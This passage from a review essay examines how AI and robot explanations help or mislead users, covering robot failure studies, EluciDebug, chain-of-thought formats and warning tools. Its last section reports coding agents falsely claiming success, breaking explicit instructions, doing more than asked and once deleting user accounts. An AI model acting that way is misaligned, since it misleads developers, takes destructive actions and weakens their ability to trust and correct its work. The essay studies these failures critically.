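However, the low and medium groups differed by only three people. If the two explanations worked equally well, a gap at least that large would still appear about 36% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The evidence from speed is stronger, since people took longer to resolve the failure after the medium explanation than after the low one (p = 0.006) or the high one (p = 0.045). The paper gives the statistic for the overall test of speed only as "x", apparently an unfilled placeholder. The trouble did not last, since all 11 people on the fixed medium schedule resolved the carry failure in both of the later rounds that the paper reports.

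### The later rounds

The paper's tables for rounds 3 and 4 appear to have their labels swapped. According to the text, every group resolved more than 80% of carry failures in round 3, but the table labelled round 3 gives 73% for the slow-shrinking group. The text also describes that group getting worse in round 4, when the robot stopped speaking, but the tables as labelled show it improving. The text and the graphs it describes match the numbers only if the labels are swapped, so the next table uses the swapped labels.

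| Schedule | Carry, round 3 | Carry, round 4 | Place, round 3 | Place, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed low | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Fixed medium | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 |
| Fixed high | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Slow shrinking | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 (gestures only) | 5 of 11 | 2 of 11 (gestures only) |
| Rapid shrinking | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

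With the printed labels, taking away the robot's speech would have raised the slow group's successes with place failures from two to five, but with the labels swapped, it cut them from five to two. The tables also report perfect success with pick failures in round 3, although the researchers had not planned any pick failures for that round.

Practice did not help people who heard only low explanations. Two of 11 resolved the place failure in round 1, two in round 3 and two in round 4, although it was the same pen box each time. The robot had no line telling people that the box was on the wrong shelf, and repeating "Place it for me" gives little help to someone who believes they have just placed it.

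People who had heard one high explanation seemed to remember some of it. In round 3, all the groups except fixed medium and fixed high heard the low explanation. Five people on the slow schedule and seven on the rapid one resolved the place failure, compared with two of the people who had only ever heard the low explanation. Round 2 did not include a place failure, so before round 3 the slow and rapid groups had heard the same things about placing objects. Across those two groups, 12 of 22 people resolved the failure.

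When the robot stopped speaking in round 4, the slow group did worse with both carry and place failures. Khanna and colleagues conclude that people still needed an explanation. But successes with place failures also fell by three on the rapid schedule, from seven to four, and those people heard the same low explanation in both rounds. So the robot's silence may not explain the slow group's decline. People on both schedules may have been forgetting what they heard in round 1, or the declines may be due to chance. The carry failures fit the researchers' conclusion a little better, because successes fell by three in the slow group and by only one in the rapid group.

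The robot was silent in the last round, but all 11 people on the slow schedule still resolved the pick failures, and eight resolved the carry failure, using its gestures and what they had learned earlier. Gestures are probably a poor substitute for speech when people are new to a problem, though. *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation* compared head movements alone with head movements accompanied by arm gestures, projected images or speech. Participants preferred speech to the non-verbal and visual cues.

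### Whether shorter explanations are good enough

Khanna and colleagues accept the hypothesis that people on the shrinking schedules performed about as well in the last rounds as people who always heard high explanations, because they found no significant difference. With 11 people in a group, that is weak support. In round 3, eight people succeeded with place failures on the fixed high schedule and seven on the rapid one. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with the fixed high schedule being anywhere from about 40 percentage points better to nearly 30 points worse. In round 4, the figures were eight and four, and even this difference isn't statistically significant.

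The paper also rejects the hypothesis that people on the shrinking schedules would do better than people who had heard only low explanations. Yet in its discussion, the paper says that users respond better to a low explanation after hearing a high one, and calls this a strong justification for shrinking explanations. The round 3 counts differ in that direction, but they don't show the effect reliably.

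Shortening the explanation is supposed to save time. For a place failure, the high explanation and request total 34 words and the low ones nine, so shortening saves perhaps ten seconds of speech. The researchers' measure of how long people took doesn't include this saving, because they started the clock when the robot finished speaking. Saving ten seconds would be useful in a warehouse where the same failure occurs all day, but much less useful if the box then ends up on the wrong shelf. A compromise would be to drop the cause and the last successful step after the first time but keep the location.

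Khanna and colleagues recruited 69 people and excluded 12 because the robot had failed in ways they hadn't planned. That leaves 57, but the paper gives a total of 55 and does not explain the difference. Two people can change the success rate of an 11-person group by 18 percentage points. The researchers say they could not draw firm conclusions from five groups of this size, and they planned a closer comparison of the fixed low schedule with the two shrinking ones. KTH's *Publications by Parag Khanna*, a list that runs to June 2026, includes later papers based on recordings of the same people, but no larger repeat of the experiment.

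### Satisfaction and confusion

After each round, participants rated the explanations on eight questions about qualities such as clarity, completeness and usefulness. The researchers expected people to prefer more detail, but ratings did not differ significantly between the three levels after round 1 (p = 0.29), round 3 or round 4. Yet success with place failures had ranged from two in 11 to 20 in 33. Someone who puts a box on the upper shelf and sees the robot carry on probably thinks they have helped, so they have no reason to complain about the explanation. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys might keep an explanation that leads most people to the wrong repair.

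Two later papers looked for signs of trouble in people's facial expressions instead. *REFLEX Dataset* (Khanna, Naoum and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of the same 55 people, with emotion scores estimated by software from their faces. People appeared less confused by pick failures than by carry and place failures, in line with the success rates.

In *Adapting Robot's Explanation for Failures Based on Observed Human Behavior*, Naoum, Khanna and colleagues (2025) then designed a rule for adjusting the explanation's level of detail to each person. A program predicts whether the person will be confused, using the type of failure, the person's expressions, gaze and gestures, and whether the explanation is about to get shorter. The robot shortens the explanation if the program predicts that this won't cause confusion, and adds detail if it predicts confusion even at the current level. Otherwise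 the level stays the same.

The researchers checked the rule against 439 recorded failures. The software had classed the person as confused in 90 of them. The rule would have added detail in 56 cases, including 50 of the 90, but it would have shortened the explanation in another 39 of the 90. The program's accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 79.5% for predicting "not confused" every time. No participant had heard an explanation get longer, so the recordings cannot show whether more detail would have cleared up the confusion.

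Confusion may also be the wrong thing to look for. In the first round, the software classed between 20% and 40% of people as confused by the carry and place failures, but 30 of the 55 people (55%) failed to resolve the place failure, so some must have got it wrong without looking confused. A camera pointed at the shelf would catch mistakes that one pointed at people's faces would miss.

Other researchers base the level of detail on what each user has already learned. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions (2025)* describes a kitchen robot that uses a language model to shorten its explanations as the user's knowledge grows, and to remind users of things it explained weeks ago. The evaluation used synthetic data, so it doesn't show whether real users remember what the robot assumes they know.

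### Other failures and other responses

A more recent experiment with a different robot also found that the value of a robot's message about its error depends on the type of failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six picture puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or moved its arm without having gripped the piece. It then either ignored the error, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any fixes needed, or named the error and apologised. After naming a wrong placement or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake itself.

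After wrong placements and failed grips, people trusted the robot more if it had acknowledged the error than if it had ignored it (p < 0.001). Acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference, perhaps because the robot had already started moving again and there was nothing left to fix. The vague message raised trust about as much as the precise one, even though the precise one usually came with a repair, so admitting that something is wrong may be enough to raise trust. But Khanna and colleagues' participants could not have learned which shelf to use from a vague message, and Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence, not whether people fixed the errors.

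They also compared 18 people who saw the same failure three times with 36 who saw three different ones. Average trust on a 7-point scale fell from 6.66 to 5.69 after the first failure, and the two groups' trust did not differ reliably after that. People who saw a different failure the second time rated the robot as less intelligent than people who saw a repeat, but this gap disappeared by the third failure. People may forgive a repeated failure slightly more easily, but the evidence is weak.

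Robots may be able to explain some failures before they happen. LeMasurier (2024) compared a system that explained failures afterwards with one that predicted problems and explained them in advance. People rated the advance explanations as more understandable and timely, and they trusted the predictive system more. If Baxter had been able to weigh or recognise the cloth bag, it could have told the person that the bag was too heavy before they put it into its gripper.

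A robot can also work around a problem without asking for help. Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, gave 162 people stories about a household robot that could not do as it was told. In one, a user asked it to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else had told it to keep the counter clear because of painting, so it put them on the table. People trusted the robot more, and were more satisfied with it, when it found an alternative and explained itself than when it did neither. Every alternative came with some explanation, so the study doesn't show how people would react to a robot that put things somewhere else without explaining why. According to people's comments, the best response also depended on whether the problem involved safety, privacy or a complicated task. In a follow-up with 24 people and a physical robot, the best response also depended on how serious the risk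 was.

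## An email sorter and a mathematics chatbot whose reasoning users corrected

EluciDebug, a program that sorted messages into folders, let people correct the reasons behind its decisions, so one correction could improve many later ones. The people who helped the shelf-filling robot could put a box where its arm could not reach, but they could not change how the robot worked. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*) built EluciDebug to test two-way explanation, in which the program shows why it made a decision and the user changes the reasons that are wrong.

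### How the program sorted messages

EluciDebug looked like an email program. In the experiment, it had to sort messages from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. It began with only five sorted messages on each topic and had 1,185 left to sort.

It used naive Bayes, a method that scores each folder by how likely that folder is to contain the words in the message:

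score of a folder = (share of sorted messages in that folder) × (probability of each word in the message, all multiplied together)

probability of a word in a folder = (virtual + real occurrences of the word) ÷ (virtual + real occurrences of all the words the program uses)

The sorter picks the folder with the higher score. Virtual occurrences are imaginary appearances of a word, normally one per word, that keep a word that has never appeared in a folder from reducing the folder's whole score to zero. EluciDebug let users change the number of virtual occurrences per word.

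As an invented example, suppose the program uses ten words, which have appeared a combined 30 times in each folder. Adding one virtual occurrence per word brings each folder's total to 40. A new message contains two of the words, "goalie" and "season".

| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Real occurrences of "goalie" | 1 | 0 |
| Real occurrences of "season" | 3 | 9 |
| Probability of "goalie" | 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05 | 1 ÷ 40 = 0.025 |
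| Probability of "season" | 4 ÷ 40 = 0.10 | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.00625 |

The folders are the same size, so the email goes to the one with the larger product. That is baseball, with 56% of the combined score. A user who knows that baseball has no goalies can drag up the hockey bar for "goalie", which might raise the word's virtual occurrences in hockey from 1 to 11. The hockey total is now 50, so "goalie" has a probability of 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24 and "season" has a probability of 4 ÷ 50 = 0.08. Their product is 0.0192, and the email goes to hockey instead, with 75% of the combined score.

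Moving the message into the hockey folder would also reverse this decision, but the program would then count "season" as evidence of hockey too, which the user didn't mean.

As users sort more messages, the number of real occurrences grows and would eventually outweigh a fixed number of virtual ones. EluciDebug therefore increased the virtual occurrences in proportion, so a user's correction kept its influence.

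### Principles for explaining and correcting

Kulesza and colleagues argue that an explanation should be sound (true to how the program works) and complete (covering everything the program uses) without overwhelming people. For each message, their email sorter, EluciDebug, showed the words it had used to choose a folder, with larger type for words that favoured one folder more strongly, and a bar chart of the folder sizes. A separate panel listed every word the program knew. To keep that list short, the program started with the ten most informative words, because using up to 50 had not made it more accurate in the researchers' tests.

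Their other principles concern corrections. Users should be able to correct the program within the explanation itself, and the program should always act on the correction. They should also be able to undo it, because well-meant feedback can make a program worse, and people experiment more freely when they can go back. EluciDebug allowed unlimited undo. The program should also show the effect of each change, however small. EluciDebug used green and red arrows to mark rises and falls in its confidence, and a grey background to mark messages that had just switched folders.

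### Faster correction, and its limits

The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. Forty used the full version, and 37 used one that showed no reasons and only let them sort messages by hand. The table gives the averages, with accuracy again measured by the F1 score. All the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

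| Measure | Full version | Sorting only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
| Gain in F1 per action (percentage points) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Final F1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 if the program used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the program (0–24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could correct the program's reasons improved it about twice as much with each action. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the ten the program had chosen.

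The fourth row is evidence against the method. After the experiment, the researchers rebuilt each person's program to use all the words in the messages that person had sorted, and the programs of people who had only sorted did better. Those people had supplied almost four times as many examples. For the same number of actions, though, their programs never did better, so correcting reasons seems most worthwhile when examples are scarce or slow to label. The word tools may also have distracted people from sorting, since three users of the full version sorted no messages.

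The understanding score came from a quiz in which people explained how the program would sort 12 short messages about swimming and tennis. On words with no obvious link to the topic, users of the full version scored 6.8 out of 8, against 2.8 for the other group. However, the researchers gave only the first group a list of the program's words to use during the quiz, so the gap partly reflects their ability to look up answers. Few people in either group understood that folder size mattered (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8). The full version had displayed it in a bar chart, so people evidently overlook some of the reasons a program shows them.

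### Rewriting a chatbot's solutions for readers

A language model can show its chain of thought, the steps it writes on the way to an answer. It has no short list of words whose weights a user can adjust, but the user can look for the step that went wrong. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether people would find and fix more mistakes if the model wrote those steps for readers.

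The model, Llama 3.3 70B, solved school-level word problems either in ordinary continuous text or in a structured format. In the structured format, it first listed the facts and the question, then divided the solution into self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, the premises it relied on and its partial result, with labels that let the software display them separately. Readers could click a premise to highlight the earlier steps it came from. If they found a mistake, they wrote feedback on that step, and the model kept everything before it and rewrote the rest.

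The rewriting did not make the model worse at mathematics (95.9% correct against 95.3% on 1,319 problems), but it made the solutions about three times as long.

Schröppel recruited 122 people online and kept 80, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text, which suggested they were using outside tools. Each person checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, and wrote feedback on any they thought were wrong.

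| Measure | Rewritten steps (37 people) | Ordinary text (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged correctly | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| People who spotted at least one wrong answer | 13 | 24 |
| Share of wrong answers put right by feedback, among those people | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |

The group using the rewritten version did worse on both measures of performance, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that the rewrite harmed people's checking, and there is no sign that it helped. Neither group was good at judging answers, since guessing would have produced a score of about 0.5.

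The second row may be the most informative. About two-thirds of the people who read the rewritten steps missed both wrong answers, compared with 44% of those who read ordinary text. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time. The third row leaves out the people who missed both, who had no opportunity to give useful feedback. Counting them as having corrected nothing would lower the two shares in that row to about 0.13 and 0.33.

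People still rated the rewritten version as more useful and easier to use. The evidence for usefulness is weak, because Schröppel tested only for a difference in the expected direction, and a two-sided test would probably not have found a significant one. Even so, people felt better equipped to check the chatbot but did not check it any better. Similarly, the shelf-filling robot's helpers were equally satisfied with explanations that led to very different results.

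Schröppel suggests that the extra length cancelled out the benefit of clearer structure. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They showed 125 students solutions with planted errors, changing only how the steps were presented. Students who read plain text found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Those who saw a diagram with each quantity in its own colour found it 85.2% of the time, and those who used two other interactive formats found it close to 80% of the time.

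Their other main result is less informative because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Students correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the diagram, but calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The study therefore shows that a better layout helps people who are already looking for an error, but not that it would stop them from rejecting correct answers.

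### Getting the correction into the reasoning

Even when a user finds a mistake, a chatbot may not use the feedback properly. In *InterFeedback* (2025), which tested models that are now well out of date, GPT-4o corrected 41.9% of its wrong answers after a first round of human feedback, and 30–40% of the questions remained unsolved after two rounds.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a written correction can fail. The model may make a correct part wrong, repeat the mistake, or fix it and then make a new one further on. The paper proposes that users edit the faulty sentence in the model's own answer, delete whatever depended on it and let the model continue from there. This is close to what EluciDebug's users did, because in both cases people make the correction in the explanation itself.

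In their tests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of a set of very hard science questions after nine rounds of editing, compared with 46% after nine rounds of written feedback. No person was involved in these rounds; another language model, which had the right answers, found the errors and made the edits. In a separate study, experts who revised summaries reported less fatigue when they could edit directly, and were happiest when they could both edit and send messages. Users of *Dango* (2025), a tool that writes scripts for cleaning data, also liked being able to edit a plain-language description of the step that was wrong.

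EluciDebug's naive Bayes program makes its decisions from word counts, so changing the counts changes the reasons for those decisions. But a language model's written steps may not accurately record how it reached its answer. Editing them can still work, because the model uses the edited text to generate the next sentence, but the user can't be sure that the faulty sentence caused the error.

### Warnings with and without an obvious fix

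Even a six-step solution is hard to check, and an agent that cleans a dataset, trains a model and reports the results may produce hundreds of lines of code and messages. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, found that such agents rarely crashed but often delivered complete-looking results with hidden mistakes. In the paper's example, an agent deletes every row with a missing value, which discards each shop's early sales records.

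MUSE runs alongside the agent, summarises its work at five levels of detail and attaches warnings to suspicious steps. A user can ask why a warning appeared, then press a button to see suggested fixes and send one to the agent. The researchers compared three groups of five people. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. One group used MUSE. A second saw summaries and warnings from the same detection method, but had to arrange any fixes themselves. The third saw the agent's raw messages.

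Users of MUSE fixed an average of 2.8 warnings each, compared with 0.8 in the group that had only warnings (p = 0.012). That is roughly 14 of 36 warnings for the MUSE group and 4 of 39 for the other. Both groups saw much the same problems, but warnings alone did little to get people to intervene.

MUSE's users asked for seven revisions in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model, such as a warning that it had split the data into training and test sets only once. Warnings about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question, even though 56% of all warnings concerned unchecked assumptions about the data's structure and only 12% concerned single splits.

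Chen and colleagues conclude that people act on warnings with a clear remedy and leave those that require knowledge of the subject. That seems right, since anyone can tell an agent to repeat a test. But if the agent has assumed that a zero in the sales column means no sales, only someone who knows the business can say whether the shop was closed that day. The suggested fixes made decisions easy to carry out but did not give people the knowledge to make them. The conclusion is based on the choices of five people, so it needs a larger test.

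Fixing a warning also doesn't necessarily correct a mistake, because a language model produced the warnings from a list of rules and some may have been wrong. The MUSE group and the warnings-only group each completed nine of their ten tasks, against five of ten for people with raw messages. Yet MUSE's users trusted their results much more than the warnings-only group did. Faults that the researchers' pass-or-fail marking missed may have justified this extra trust, but the success rates don't show that.

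### Reasons that make errors look acceptable

All these tools are built on the assumption that seeing a system's reasons makes its errors easier to find. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, found a small effect in the opposite direction. In two experiments, they showed 349 people handwritten digits that a program had labelled, some of them wrongly. Some people also saw three similar digits from the program's training data as an explanation. If the program had read a 6 as a 0, for example, they saw three 0s that looked like 6s. The rest saw three unrelated digits.

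People rated how correct each label was, from 1 to 5. Explanations raised their ratings of wrong labels from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They did not change ratings of right labels or overall trust in the program, which depended on how many errors people saw. The increases were 0.3 or 0.4 of the typical spread of ratings, and people still recognised the labels as wrong. The examples made the errors easier to understand, so people were slightly more forgiving of them.

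Almost every adult can read a 6, so these people could check the label without the explanation. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, repeated the task with 96 English speakers, who judged both familiar digits and numerals from Kannada, a southern Indian language. All of them saw similar examples as explanations. They identified 77% of the errors in the familiar digits but only 43% in the Kannada ones, and they rated the explanations of the Kannada errors as fairly helpful (3.71 out of 5). The researchers say the explanations did not help people find the Kannada errors, but the experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show what effect they had.

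*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did include such a group. The study gave high-school graduates answers to university entrance questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The questions were chosen to be too hard for most of them, and half of the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation.

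| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

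Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures fit that conclusion for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides cut acceptance of wrong answers by much, and even that result is uncertain. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so it could be off by ten points either way.

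On this evidence, whether reasons expose an error depends on whether the reader can check them against something else. An EluciDebug user knew that baseball has no goalies, and a student can redo a multiplication in a coloured diagram. Someone who cannot read Kannada or solve the physics problem can rely only on the explanation, and an explanation written to support an answer will support a wrong one too. Arguments against the answer give such a reader at least one reason to doubt it. The form of the explanation also matters, because people who could have checked Schröppel's word problems still missed errors in long solutions.

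The household robot was an easier case because it stopped, so people knew something had failed and only needed to learn what. A wrong answer doesn't show that anything has failed, so an explanation that merely sounds reasonable can remove the reader's only reason to look further.

People's ratings of whether an explanation helped them are a poor measure of whether it did. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, but those arguments also led them to accept the most wrong answers. When participants found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

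## Developers correcting coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a developer's plain-language requests in a software project. It reads the project's files, edits the code, runs commands and reports what it has done. Like the data-analysis agents that MUSE monitored, it often reports success when its work contains mistakes.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a real example in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A developer's program kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the rest of the program needed them. The agent reread its code and found the fault only after the developer restarted the server, saw the same errors and said so. The code had created no tables because it split a file of database commands into chunks and discarded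 any chunk that began with a comment, as every chunk did.

### How often developers push back

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects, with 229,000 user messages. The developers had all installed Entire.io, a tool that records coding sessions alongside the code.

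Claude Code users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response) and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%. Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, accounts for about 69% of the sessions.

Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent, for example by pointing out a data field it overlooked. In a rejection, the user undoes or refuses the work. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that something does not work, as the developer with the missing tables did.

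Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, labelled each message after reading the session up to that point. To test it, two researchers labelled 100 messages by hand. They agreed on whether a message was pushback 94% of the time, but the model matched their final labels only 79% of the time, and 67% when it also had to name the kind of pushback. GPT-5.4 did better (83% and 74%) but cost much more to run on so many long transcripts. If the small model's mistakes were mostly missed pushback or mostly false positives, the true rate of pushback could be well above or below 45.7%.

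That figure is also not an error rate, because the labelling instructions count a change of mind as a correction. A message like "actually, let's do X instead" is pushback even if the agent did exactly what the user had asked. Pushback reached 74% in messages about the look and layout of user interfaces, perhaps because people often don't know what they want a page to look like until they see one.

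The April 2026 release of *SWE-chat* contained only about 6,000 sessions, with pushback in 41% of turns and interruptions in 5%. The difference from the September release doesn't show that agents got worse, because the number of projects more than tripled between the releases and the rate of pushback in the September data stayed fairly steady from January onwards.

### What the disagreements are about

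Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what went wrong in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports developers' chats with coding agents. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to the agent, then discarded almost half of those it found for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

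GPT-5.4 also labelled what had gone wrong. An episode can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own progress falsely or too early | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
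| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The most common problem is that agents do things developers had already tried to prevent. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the approval developers had asked for. When developers correct these mistakes, their help mostly repeats earlier instructions.

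Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken instructions and false progress reports made up a growing share of them. Because the total fell, false reports may not have become more frequent. When Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and the command line separately, the share of broken instructions rose significantly in both, but the share of false reports did not rise significantly in either. Part of the overall rise in the share of false reports may therefore come from developers moving to the command line, where false reports are a larger share of episodes.

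Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) reached a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer pushed back, so their data leave out any mistake the agent noticed and fixed before the developer commented. This partly explains why the agents seem almost never to correct themselves. The low rate of resolution is also misleading. A developer whose problem is solved often just makes the next request, while one who gives up may fix the code by hand, and the log looks much the same in both cases.

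In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, and the damage was hard to reverse in just 11. In one of these, an agent setting up passwordless login deleted a project's existing user accounts, then proposed further changes that would have deleted them again.

### Whose sessions the logs contain

All these developers worked on public projects and chose to publish their sessions, so they are probably early adopters and may be more comfortable than most with correcting an agent. The logs contain no proprietary company code. Agents might do worse on such code when it is old and undocumented, or better when it is tidy. About 16% of the sessions in the September version of SWE-chat come from Entire.io's own project.

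Some failures are also missing from the logs. If a developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session may never become public. If a developer fixes the agent's code in an editor without telling the agent, the logs don't include the fix. Tang and colleagues point out that these silent fixes hide small coding mistakes more than instructions the agent violated, which people tend to complain about.

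The studies also overlap. Yang and colleagues drew their examples from SWE-chat, starting from episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as false reports, so agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

### Errors behind a report of success

In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were complete. The developer tried the feature and got a database error, because the program needed a column that did not exist.

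The agent's report gave this developer a reason not to check the work. Developers in that position have to test the work anyway and find what is broken before they can correct it.

Genuine evidence can make an agent's mistake harder to find. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. The contribution the developer wanted to update had not changed, and the developer noticed only because the project's web page still showed conflicts.

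The researchers analysed 339 such claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Most (69.3%) overstated success. Some misreported a number, an action or the result of a check (13.3%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%), or credited real work to the wrong file or version (8.3%).

After the false claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes, though the median time was only 5.6 minutes. These times include the agent's recorded responses and actions but not the gaps before each user message. They therefore exclude the time developers spent testing the work and finding the error, which is probably much of what they lose to a false report.

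Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that must be annoyance at broken software, but dissatisfied users kept giving useful help. One wrote that they had rebuilt the program, tried it on new data and found it "broken still", so the agent knew what to test next. Another offered to move the session to a Windows machine, where the failure could be reproduced.

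Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 agent reports at random, whether or not a user had complained, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. They applied a strict standard, failing, for example, an agent that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which focused mostly on serious misconduct, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions. The two figures are compatible, since most false claims are presumably exaggerations or careless mistakes.

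Developers can't check everything an agent does, and the checks they do make may mislead them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that the code worked. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers report both the largest gains in productivity and the most trouble reviewing agents' work. These developers therefore have the greatest need for accurate reports from agents, but are also the least able to notice when a report is wrong.

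In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built and improved other AI agents, then wrote final reports. The record did not support nine of these reports, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. This small result suggests that developers can generally believe an agent that admits a problem and should save their checking for claims of success.

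Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. It caught 87% of the false claims, compared with 60% when the researchers simply asked the same model to look for them. They have not yet tested whether the detector's warnings help developers correct more errors.

### How well agents explain their errors

In the missing-tables case, the agent's second explanation was correct and specific. It is hard to say how typical that is, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent admitted the problem. None of these studies measured how often agents correctly explain their own errors.

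The closest evidence is about the claims agents make while working on a task. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that agents were wrong in 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. An explanation of a failed fix consists mostly of the last two kinds of claim. It also concerns code that the agent has already misunderstood once, so more than one in seven of its claims could be wrong.

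Agents also state guesses as facts. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an app played no sound, and an assessment the agent had delegated suggested one component as a possible cause. In its final report, the agent wrote that this component "doesn't carry audio data", although it had observed nothing that pointed to that component rather than the others. A developer who believed the report might have replaced a part that worked.

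Tang and colleagues describe a developer whose website would not build because of warnings in particular files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and that outdated settings on the hosting service were to blame. This steered the developer towards clearing stored data and creating placeholder files, and the next build failed with the same errors in the same files.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested whether better explanations help people choose a fix. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each studied three failures by a coding agent. For one failure they had only the raw log of the agent's actions. For another they also had an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and for the third a structured report with a diagram, a cause and recommended fixes.

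Developers named the cause correctly 42% of the time with the raw log, 68% with the chatbot's explanation and 89% with the structured report. Two reviewers rated the developers' proposed fixes 2.6, 3.4 and 4.3 out of 5, respectively. Non-technical participants scored lower but improved in the same order.

This is weak evidence about agents in real use. The failing agent, which ran on GPT-4, did not write the explanations, and participants proposed fixes but did not implement them. The structured report also recommended fixes, so participants could score well by repeating its advice. The paper also has inconsistencies. It lists one planning failure among 32 failures but later reports that 43.8% were planning failures.

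The studies of real sessions did not track how developers decided what to do after reading an agent's explanation. Logs showing this would be stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues' examples suggest that developers often skip the explanation and run the program again, which is sensible when the previous explanation was wrong.

### What corrections achieve

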